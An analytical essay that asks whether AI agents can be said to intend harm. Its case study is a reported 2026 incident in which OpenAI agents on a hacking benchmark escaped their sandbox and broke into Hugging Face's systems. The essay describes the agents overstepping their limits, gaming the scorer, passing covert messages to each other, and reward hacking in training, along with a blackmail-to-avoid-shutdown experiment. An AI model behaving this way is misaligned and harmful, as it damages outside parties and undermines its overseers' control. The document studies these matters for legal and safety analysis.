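# Attributing intent to AI agents that cause harm while pursuing a harmless task

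## The Hugging Face intrusion and the degrees of intent

An AI agent is a single run of an AI model that plans and acts through software tools to complete an assigned task. Agents sometimes harm people or organisations that have nothing to do with the task. A person who did the same thing might have meant the harm, known it would follow, taken the risk or failed to notice it, and courts, employers and onlookers treat those cases differently. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether these distinctions apply to software. The answer affects whom to blame and what to repair, since an agent that misread its surroundings needs a different remedy from one that read them correctly and went ahead.

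A case from July 2026 illustrates the disagreement. Agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

### What happened in July 2026

The test was a benchmark of 898 exercises from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), based on real flaws in everyday programs, a browser engine and the Linux operating system. Each exercise gives an agent a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to turn this into a working attack on a target inside the test and prove it by retrieving a secret string, the flag. In the paper's design, the agent passes only if it retrieves the flag and a second AI system confirms, from the record of the run, that it used the flaw the exercise specifies.

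The exercises are hard. The strongest model in the original trials solved 157 of them, with a two-hour limit on each. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some exercises cannot be solved honestly, because the specified flaw cannot be exploited.

The assigned goal was to pass an exercise by attacking only the software that the test supplied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Researchers from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

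OpenAI ran the exercises in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the agents. OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters that normally block them, in order to measure the most the models could do. The sandbox's only intended link to the outside was an internal service for installing software packages. From 8 July, agents found ways to reach the open internet through that service. They also used it to leave one another messages, although OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the messaging and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

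On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to enter its production infrastructure, the machines that serve its customers. In under thirteen hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

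Hugging Face published its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. By then its staff had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the attack, but they did not know whose model it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, while investigating an alert on its network. The next day, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had sought the test solutions in Hugging Face's database. In the summary of its technical timeline, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face likewise treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the solutions.

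METR later revised this account. Most of the agents already had a correct flag, because they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags. They mainly wanted information from Hugging Face about the scorer, the automated program that determines whether an agent has passed. They expected it to reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, and they were looking for a way to fool it. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

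OpenAI described the damage in a technical report dated 26 August. Agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one underlying machine, obtained production credentials, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into publicly accessible datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

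According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached the company's products.

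Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company found no bulk copying of databases on the machines it examined, which does not establish that no data left its systems. The agents also had write access to systems that they did not change.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. In a later chapter of the same report, it describes the agents as a collective that "successfully completed its objectives". Both descriptions can be true if "unintended" refers to what OpenAI wanted and "objectives" to what the agents were working towards. But neither word establishes whether the agents meant to break in, and criminal lawyers have had to find more exact terms for that question.

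### Four grades, three kinds of element

The standard American terms for degrees of intent come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. *MPC culpability definitions*, a page in an online casebook on H2O, explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. The Code is not itself law, but New Jersey is among the states that adopted its definitions almost word for word, as Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) shows.

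In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, the law professor Kenneth Simons gives an example of the confusion that the older terms can cause. In a 1997 Massachusetts murder trial, the judge told the jury to decide whether a nanny had acted with "malice" by asking whether a reasonable person, in the circumstances known to her, would have known that her intentional act created a substantial risk of death. Although the words "intentional" and "known" make this test sound demanding, Simons observes that it would also convict a learner driver of murder for intentionally changing lanes on a busy road, forgetting to check the blind spot and killing someone.

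The Code's remedy is to split an offence into elements and consider the person's state of mind towards each one. There are three kinds of element, which another H2O casebook page defines. Conduct is the physical act, a result is what the act causes, and an attendant circumstance is a fact that is true when the person acts.

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon. To be on time, he cuts across a private garden and flattens some seedlings. Walking across the garden is his conduct. The circumstances are that the garden is private and that he doesn't have the owner's permission. The flattened seedlings are a result.

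Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* ranks four states of mind, of which purpose is the highest. A person acts purposely when his "conscious object" is to engage in certain conduct or cause a certain result. For a circumstance, he need only be aware of it, or believe or hope that it exists. Knowledge ranks lower because the person need not want the conduct or the result. He acts knowingly if he is aware of the nature of his conduct and of the circumstances, and, for a result, if he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. He also counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it is not.

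Recklessness and negligence both involve a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. A reckless person is aware of the risk and disregards it, which is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. A negligent person should notice the risk but does not, and that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. Negligence is the only one of the four degrees of intent that does not require awareness of the risk, so it is worth considering for an actor whose awareness is disputed.

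Each grade can attach to each kind of element. For the courier the combinations look like this:

| Grade | Conduct: crossing the garden | Circumstance: the garden is private | Result: flattened seedlings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He sets out to cross it | He knows it is private, or hopes so because it will be empty | He stamps the seedlings down to clear a path |
| Knowledge | He is aware that he has left the pavement | He has read the sign on the gate | He sees that they fill the only way through |
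| Recklessness | In thick fog he suspects that he has left the pavement, and walks on | He thinks it may well be private and does not check | He sees dug soil, suspects that something is growing there, and takes the straight line |
| Negligence | Busy with his phone, he does not notice that he has left the pavement | He walks past a large sign without seeing it | He gives no thought to what is underfoot, in a garden, in spring |

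A single walk can involve several rows. The courier may cross the garden on purpose, know that it is private and be only reckless about the seedlings. If he thinks the garden is a public path, he still crosses it on purpose, but he no longer knows the circumstance that makes crossing wrong. The *Model Penal Code* covers this case without a separate theory of mistakes, because a mistake is a defence when it shows that the state of mind the offence requires was missing. Not knowing that there was a law against trespass would not normally be a defence. The grades also nest, so proof of purpose is enough wherever the law requires only knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

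The fog and phone examples in the table are a little strained, and Simons thinks the category itself is the reason. He doubts that states of mind towards conduct are worth keeping as a category. It rarely helps to ask whether a burglar was "reckless" about entering a building, because he entered voluntarily unless somebody threw him through the door. The important question is usually about some feature of the act that lawyers can treat as a circumstance. With a crime of insulting people in a way likely to provoke violence, for instance, speaking is the conduct and the insulting character of the words is a circumstance. Breaking into a computer can be analysed the same way. Sending commands to a server is ordinary conduct that millions of programs carry out all day, and the lack of permission is the circumstance that makes it a problem.

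Two of Simons's other doubts matter for using the grades as a scale. First, the Code does not specify how close to 100 per cent "practically certain" has to be, or whether 80 per cent would be enough. Second, a higher grade may not always be worse. A courier who knows that he will crush one seedling seems less blameworthy than one who leaves the gate open beside a busy road and knowingly risks the owner's dog running into traffic.

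### Ends, means and side effects

The grades are based on what a person wanted, knew or should have noticed, and are less informative about where a harm fits in his plan. To describe that, writers still use the distinction between direct and oblique intention that Jeremy Bentham drew in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when he foresaw it as likely, but the prospect of it played no part in leading him to act.

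Direct intention divides further into ultimate and mediate intention. A person ultimately intends a result he wants for its own sake, and mediately intends one he wants only because it leads to something else. These results are now usually called ends and means, and a result that is neither is a side effect.

Suppose the courier finds the gate locked and forces the latch. Delivering on time is his end, and breaking the latch is a means to it. Trampling the seedlings on the way is a side effect, even if he clearly foresees it. One way to tell a means from a side effect is to imagine that the harm had not occurred. The delivery would have gone just as well if the seedlings had survived, but he would not have got in if the latch had held. His feelings don't affect the distinction, so breaking the latch is a means even if he regrets it more than trampling the plants. The type of harm doesn't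 decide the matter either, because the courier in the table who stamps the seedlings down to clear a path damages them as a means.

The two vocabularies overlap but do not match exactly. Direct intent corresponds to purpose, on the usual reading that a person's conscious object includes both means and ends. Oblique intent is close to knowledge, but Bentham required only that the consequence appear likely, while the Code requires practical certainty, so some of what he would call obliquely intentional is recklessness under the Code.

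Legal codes define "intentionally" differently. In the *Model Penal Code*, it means only "purposely". The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) published another model code, under which a person acts intentionally if he acts either purposely or knowingly. A courier who sees that seedlings fill his only way through, and walks on, therefore flattens them intentionally under the USIP code but not under the *Model Penal Code*. Two people can agree on every fact about the Hugging Face intrusion and still disagree about whether the agents intended the harm, simply because they use different definitions.

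### Which parts of the intrusion were which?

A degree of intent applies to one actor and one element, and the intrusion involved many of both. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. The agent that came across the exposed credentials, the one that first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, and the hundreds that joined in afterwards did different things with different information, so there may be no single degree of intent that applies to all of them.

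Another difficulty is that the Code's terms were made for people, so applying "conscious object" and "aware" to software requires stand-ins. Two candidates are what an agent's plan depended on and what its recorded reasoning took into account. Neither settles whether there is a mind behind the plan, and some would object to the exercise on that ground alone, but they allow a provisional sorting by degree of intent.

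The agents' goal was to pass the exercise. They obtained credentials, ran commands and searched the internal systems, with each step opening the way to the next, and they expected the last to yield a way past the scorer. These steps look like means under the test of imagining each one away, since without the entry the agents would have had nothing to search. This holds even though the agents were wrong about the scorer. A courier who forces a latch to deliver a parcel still forces it in order to get through, even if the customer has already cancelled the order. It also makes little difference that many agents turned to cheating only when the exercise proved impossible, because the *Model Penal Code* counts a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

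No agent's plan required Hugging Face to rebuild machines, replace credentials or lose a weekend. The agents would have searched for clues in exactly the same way if the break-in had caused the company no trouble. These harms were side effects, and it is unclear whether the agents foresaw them, knew they might happen and went ahead anyway, or never considered them. The agents were perhaps least likely to have considered the precaution that Hugging Face urged on its users, who were even further removed from the exercise.

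Some of the harm is harder to classify. Agents put private data they had taken in public datasets so that they or others could collect it. Uploading the data served the plan, but exposing it to strangers did not, and in one case an agent encrypted the files first. Whether the exposure counts as part of the means or as a side effect depends on how finely one describes the act, so people who agree on the facts can disagree about which it was.

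The relevant circumstances are that the servers were real and belonged to a company outside the test, which had not agreed to take part. An agent that mistook the servers for part of the exercise would be like the courier who thinks he is on a public path, while one that knew the truth and carried on would be like the courier who has read the sign. Some agents described the attack in their recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", which puts at least those agents somewhere between suspicion and knowledge, if their reasoning is evidence of a state of mind at all.

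There are five main views of how to describe such an agent. The most sceptical is that only the developers had intentions, and that talk of an agent's purposes or knowledge is a figure of speech. A second is that the agents had a harmless aim and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect of pursuing it. Supporters of this view can appeal to double effect, the doctrine that causing a foreseen harm can be permissible where intending the same harm would not be. A third view is that the agents intended the break-in itself, as a means, because their plan could not work without it. A fourth, more cautious view is that the agents were reckless because they pressed on despite a recognised risk to an outsider, whatever their aim. Finally, some legal writers hold that courts can use an external standard to assign intent to an agent based on its conduct, without answering questions about its mind.

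## The view that only the developers had intentions

On the most sceptical of the five views, OpenAI's staff had intentions, because they chose the test, the models and the safeguards, but the agents had only tendencies acquired in training. The break-in resulted from those tendencies in a setting that the staff had failed to secure. Saying that "the agents meant to break in" is then like saying that a satnav wants you to turn left, which people say without believing that the satnav has wishes. OpenAI's description of the intrusion as an unintended by-product fits this view, because only the staff could have intended it and they did not.

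This view is convincing only if there is an explanation for how software could steal credentials and search another company's servers without any motive. OpenAI's investigation of its own training provides most of that explanation.

### How training can produce such conduct

OpenAI trained the models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, a successful route that the designers did not intend also becomes more likely. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it is an old problem. In one example from OpenAI, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course, and few people would say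 that it meant to cheat.

OpenAI found more elaborate shortcuts in the training of its newer models. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. It found a flaw that let it write files to the environment holding the hidden copy, used that flaw to reach the original, and submitted an exact duplicate. The grader rewarded the submission, which made similar behaviour more likely.

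Another agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its update time to noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface offered no way to set this time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It was rewarded for this too. An agent that stopped and reported the missing function would presumably have received no reward, so the developers had accidentally built an exercise that rewarded an agent only for exceeding the limits set for it.

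OpenAI then searched the recorded reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the intrusion. Over the part of the run that it charted, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also became more common. These trends fit the reward explanation but do not prove it. OpenAI claims only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour, and reports no comparison run in which shortcuts earned no reward.

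The message board can be explained in a similar way, without assuming that any agent planned a network. On 8 May an agent that could not reach the files for a spreadsheet task attacked the package service to get online. The attack failed but happened to leave a file on the service. Four days later an agent missing a different file left a note there asking others to upload it, and more agents came across such notes and added their own. OpenAI believes that this behaviour carried over from legitimate training, in which agents work together through a collaboration tool.

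After the intrusion, OpenAI also measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is weak evidence either way about whether the model had intentions. A sceptic can argue that a real purpose would not disappear so easily, but people also behave differently when an employer spells out the rules.

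The law professor Kate Klonick adds a political argument for the sceptical view. She thinks that stories about models pursuing goals make the company that tells them look good. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), she argues that OpenAI's first announcement turned an apology into an advertisement by describing models so capable that they fought their way out of containment. In her view, the evidence shows an ordinary firm that cut corners, and regulators who accept the company's story will design rules for the wrong problem. Her argument is a good reason to examine the staff's conduct closely, but it does not show that the agents had no intentions, because an agent could still intentionally exploit a weakness that the company carelessly left in place.

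### What OpenAI's staff knew

If only the developers had intentions, the *Model Penal Code*'s four grades apply only to them. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had the purpose of attacking Hugging Face or knew that the attack would happen. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, but Forlini points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt, which would be the most direct record of what the developers asked for. The remaining grades are recklessness, if someone was aware of the risk, and negligence, if nobody was.

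The ExploitGym paper, two of whose authors work at OpenAI, had described some of the risk by May. In trials run by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes because the agent had reached the other 90 by an unintended path. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did the same in 69 of 226 cases. The researchers read the records and found that an agent had usually come across a more useful flaw near the specified one. More rarely, an agent decided that the specified flaw could not be exploited and looked for an entirely new way in.

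The developer and writer Laurie Voss treats these results as a forecast of the intrusion, saying in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) that OpenAI "predicted this would happen". That claim is too strong, because the 90 flags came from other weaknesses within the test, and Wang and colleagues present them as a sign of capability and don't suggest that agents had escaped. The researchers' precautions are closer to a warning, since they blocked almost all internet access except for software downloads, partly to stop agents from cheating through web searches. A careful reader at OpenAI could have learned that agents abandon the assigned route when it fails and might look for answers online, but nothing in the paper suggested that they would attack another company to get them.

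The warnings from inside OpenAI were more specific. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for services that accept network connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to gain access to the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

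The agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, and the next day another alert led to a security investigation. Responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins for running commands, which showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and built a replacement. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

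According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. The automated monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The grade of fault these facts suggest depends on the person and the risk. The on-call staff in June knew that agents were moving through the network in ways nobody had authorised, and let them continue. If they also recognised a substantial risk of a wider escape, their conduct looks closer to recklessness than to negligence. The people who restarted the tests in July had seen a serious compromise, but they had tried to fix it. Someone who takes inadequate precautions has not obviously disregarded a risk, although the precautions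 may fall far short of reasonable care.

A break-in at an outside company was less likely than another escape, and on the published facts negligence is a more natural description of the fault than recklessness. But there were earlier signs. On 13 May an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face token, a credential that works like a password, to search for a missing file. On 26 May agents used more of these tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI describes the relay as part of an unrelated research workload, and does not say whether any employee knew about either episode at the time. If an employee did know, the case for recklessness towards Hugging Face would be much stronger.

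OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, that they "should have". The first wording is compatible with nobody being at fault, while the second comes close to admitting a lack of reasonable care. Internal documents may reveal more about fault than either statement. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company that week, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its records.

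OpenAI also has a reasonable argument that the risk was justified. Voss reports that several people have compared its test, run with the filters switched off, to a crash test, where removing the brakes does not make the crash a crime. Wang and colleagues had found that, with OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 was stopped before it took any action in 88.2 per cent of runs and made no progress towards an attack in the rest, so a test under those conditions would have measured the filters. But a crash test takes place on a closed track, and by 5 July OpenAI had evidence of a gap in its containment. The comparison therefore justifies switching off the filters better than it justifies resuming the test two days later.

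This part of the sceptical view holds up well, since humans were at fault in many ways. But if the agents could not intend anything and the staff did not intend the break-in, then, oddly, nobody intended it, even though it took thousands of steps, each building on the last. Voss finds a similar result intolerable when a bot told by its maker to earn money robs a bank. A sceptic can reply that nobody intends a chemical leak either, yet the plant's operators still answer for it. Whether the law could assign intent to the agents anyway is a separate question. Voss refuses to attribute intent to them because that would amount to granting them personhood, but still concludes that only a model formed "anything resembling intent".

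### Does it matter where a disposition came from?

Training explains how the agents came to behave as they did, but they could still have had intentions when they acted. Suppose that the courier from the earlier examples has learned to cut through gardens because customers tip him for speed. He may never have decided to make a habit of it, and the tips may explain the habit completely, but he still crosses each garden on purpose. Human desires also have a history in evolution and upbringing, and people don't normally take that history as evidence that the desires don't exist.

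This reply rules out a shortcut in the sceptic's argument, but it doesn't establish that the agents had intentions. We already know that the courier has intentions, but whether an agent has them is the point in dispute, so the agent's critics need some positive reason to think that it does.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People playing against a chess computer assume that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen, because calculating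 what its circuits will do is hopeless. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. A lectern does not, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that we didn't already know.

By that standard, there is a good case that the agents had intentions. A defender at Hugging Face who knew how OpenAI had trained them, but thought of them only as products of that training, could have predicted more probing but not where it would happen. A defender who supposed that they wanted to pass ExploitGym and believed Hugging Face held something useful could have guessed that they would open the datasets that looked related to the benchmark.

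The agents' mistake about the scorer is even harder to describe without something like a belief. Once they had a correct flag, nothing in their actual situation gave them a reason to continue. They continued because some had read the ExploitGym paper online and told the others that a flag was "necessary not sufficient". An explanation has to mention the scorer they imagined. OpenAI also explains the episode by saying that the agents "believed" the flag was not enough.

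A sceptic can accept all of this and still call the agent's intentions a metaphor, because metaphors can be useful too. Dennett's answer is that the pattern of behaviour is enough to make the beliefs real. Anyone who thinks intention requires conscious experience will disagree, and the *Model Penal Code*'s phrase "conscious object", read literally, supports them. Whether intention requires experience is the main disagreement between the sceptic and most critics. The records of the intrusion can show what role an aim played in an agent's conduct, but not whether the agent experienced anything.

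### Habits and goals that nobody designed

Some critics think that even much simpler software can have intentions. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) consider model-free agents, which learn by trial and error and have no internal model of what their actions will cause. Once training ends, such an agent looks up an action for each situation. They compare this with fast, automatic human thought, which psychologists call System 1. People brake at a red light or lock the front door without deliberating, but they still do so intentionally.

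Ashton and Franklin test the idea against a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of producing a result if he wants it, believes that the action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. The reward stands in for the want. Training stands in for the belief, because it makes an action more common when the action tends to produce the rewarded result. Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be "stretching belief too far". They also consider Duff's test of failure, under which a person intends an effect if he would regard his action as having failed without it.

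The argument has two weak points. Ashton and Franklin rely on an account of habit by the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that an intentional habit must trace back to a conscious intention. Unlike the driver, who once decided to obey traffic lights, a model-free agent never decided anything. Ashton and Franklin also conclude that such an agent may count as having intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. The developers build that environment, so this conclusion attributes part of the intention to them.

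The agents in the intrusion did more than act out of habit. They wrote out plans, predicted what commands would do and revised their methods when something failed. If Ashton and Franklin are right, these agents easily qualify as having intentions, and a sceptic who rejects their view of model-free agents still has to explain why this planning doesn't show intent.

LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, gives much the same account of training as the sceptic but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which is visible, from "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify. Engineers create explicit agency when, for example, they put a model in a loop that prompts it to continue until the task is done. Implicit agency comes from training. A model first learns what goal-directed behaviour looks like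 by learning to predict human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the model's tendency to pursue goals by rewarding it for acting effectively.

LawZero's example from real use comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In one laboratory experiment, several models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, though LawZero concedes that parts of the set-up were contrived. LawZero also has an interest in the diagnosis, because it is developing an alternative kind of AI that is supposed never to acquire such drives.

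In the intrusion, passing the exercise was an explicit goal because OpenAI had assigned it. Implicit agency would describe the aims that agents picked up along the way. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercise and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. If nobody at OpenAI had that aim, it is hard to attribute every aim to OpenAI. A sceptic can still object that LawZero defines agency by behaviour, and that the metaphor was meant to cover precisely the behaviour that looks goal-directed.

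### What a sceptic has to explain away

The sceptic has most trouble explaining how the agents organised their work. METR describes an agent called PHASEONE[big] that sent hundreds of assignments to others, after reasoning that it should set up a way to delegate and "not own everything". Some agents put their own exercise at risk by taking part in experiments to find out something useful to the rest. A reward for passing one's own exercise doesn't directly explain that. The sceptic has to say that the habit of cooperating spread from one kind of training to another, which is possible and is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened.

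Agents also questioned whether they were allowed to do something and then did it. The agent that copied the software library wrote, just before doing so, "but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." METR found agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. A habit of taking shortcuts would not need to include considering permission. The sceptic's best answer is that the doubt is also learned behaviour, because the models learned from human writing, in which people often voice a doubt before doing something they shouldn't, and training rewarded the whole sequence when it ended in a high score.

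That answer would fit anything an agent could say or do. A sceptic who gives it every time is relying on a prior belief about what kind of thing can have intentions, rather than on the agents' conduct. A more modest sceptic could say in advance what evidence would change their mind, such as proof that an agent's stated plan controls what it does next.

Investigators have a practical reason to want evidence of what drove an agent's behaviour, because the right fix depends on it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants AI companies to examine their most serious incidents and ask what underlying "motives" were at work. The quotation marks leave open whether agents literally have motives. If an agent attacks servers only because a particular trick once earned a reward, removing that trick from training may be enough. If it will use whatever works to get a passing score, it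 may find another trick.

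## The view that the harm was a side effect of a harmless aim

Someone may accept that the agents had aims but think those aims were harmless. On this view, an agent was trying to pass its exercise and had nothing against Hugging Face, and the company was harmed only because its servers seemed to hold something useful.

Within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, lawyers and company staff were describing the intrusion as a side effect of a harmless aim. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note by a British law firm, is subtitled "Harm Without Malicious Intent" and describes the models as pursuing a legitimate testing goal by methods whose consequences reached far beyond the test. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American firm, says more generally that a rogue agent need not be malicious and may just be pursuing its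 assigned goal in ways that exceed its authority. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated its destructive cloud commands.

Some of the support for this view is weaker than it looks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said there was "no malicious intent", but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* makes clear that he was talking about OpenAI, not the agents. Forlini writes that OpenAI had already ruled out malicious intent on the models' part, but the phrase does not appear in the company's announcement. OpenAI wrote that the models went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", which describes their goal but not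 how they regarded anyone affected by what they did. Still, nothing in either company's account suggests that an agent wanted Hugging Face to suffer.

The absence of malice shows only that harm was not the agents' goal. A burglar with no grudge against the householder still intends to get in. Mishcon de Reya moves from a lack of malice to a lack of intent when it considers the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. The basic offence requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, which, the firm writes, "does not appear to be the case here". That is probably right about OpenAI's staff. But the firm also describes the break-in as, for the model, one of several "merely instrumental steps towards the objective", and people normally intend the steps they take towards an objective.

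Good will alone is not enough to support the side-effect view. Its best support is the doctrine of double effect, under which harm that is foreseen but not intended is easier to justify than intended harm.

### The conditions of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who asked whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had thought not, because he believed private self-defence came from too much self-love. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his aim.

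Later Catholic writers turned this into a list. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions all hold. The act must be good in itself, or at least indifferent. He must intend the good effect and not the bad one. He must not use the bad effect to produce the good one. He must also have a "proportionately grave reason" for allowing the bad effect. Many modern defenders also require him to keep the harm as small as he can. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that this means accepting extra risk, or giving up some of the benefit, to spare the victims.

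Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bomber pilots. In McMahan's version (*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, 2009), both are fighting for a just cause, and each bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy government will surrender out of fear, and aims at the facility only because hitting it makes the biggest explosion. Both pilots make the same movements, cause the same deaths and bring about the same victory. Many people nevertheless think that only the tactical bomber may go ahead. Double effect explains why, since the children's deaths help only the terror bomber's plan.

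An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect warns against reading the doctrine as excusing any harm that a person regrets or does not ultimately want. A terror bomber might weep for the children he kills and wish he could win the war some other way, but the doctrine still would not excuse him. Proving that a harm is a side effect isn't enough to justify it either. A doctor is not permitted to treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain.

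### Applying the conditions to the intrusion

The agents' conduct led to at least three harms that the doctrine treats differently: the unauthorised entry into Hugging Face's systems, the exposure of private data, and the cost of repair.

Whether the act was wrong in itself depends on how one describes it. Sending commands to a server is morally neutral, but using other people's credentials to enter a company's production systems is not. A defender can fairly reply that unauthorised entry can be justified, as when a passer-by smashes a car window to free a child from the heat. The defender still has to show what justified it in this case.

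The three harms differ on the conditions about intention and means. The repair cost is the clearest side effect, and in this case the agents do resemble the tactical bomber. The repairs locked the agents out rather than helping any of them pass, and they happened only because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

The evidence from the data exposure is mixed. One agent encrypted files before uploading them, which supports the side-effect view because it made strangers less likely to read them. But OpenAI also reports that a script on the compromised machines posted its results, including temporary credentials, to a dataset that anyone could view, and that an agent in a separate run found and read four of the files. That part of the plan depended on others being able to reach the files.

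The entry fails these conditions because it was the agents' means of getting the information they wanted. The tactical bomber also destroys the facility on purpose, as a defender might point out, but he needs no excuse for that because the facility is a legitimate target in a just war. Hugging Face's servers had the same role in the agents' plan, but nothing made them a legitimate target.

A harm can be permissible even when it is a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and that a dentist may probe a tooth precisely to find out where it hurts. Those patients agree to the harm and benefit from it, while Hugging Face did neither. A generous defender could count it as a benefit that the company closed the weaknesses the agents had used and improved its alerts, but security researchers usually provide that benefit by reporting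 weaknesses by email.

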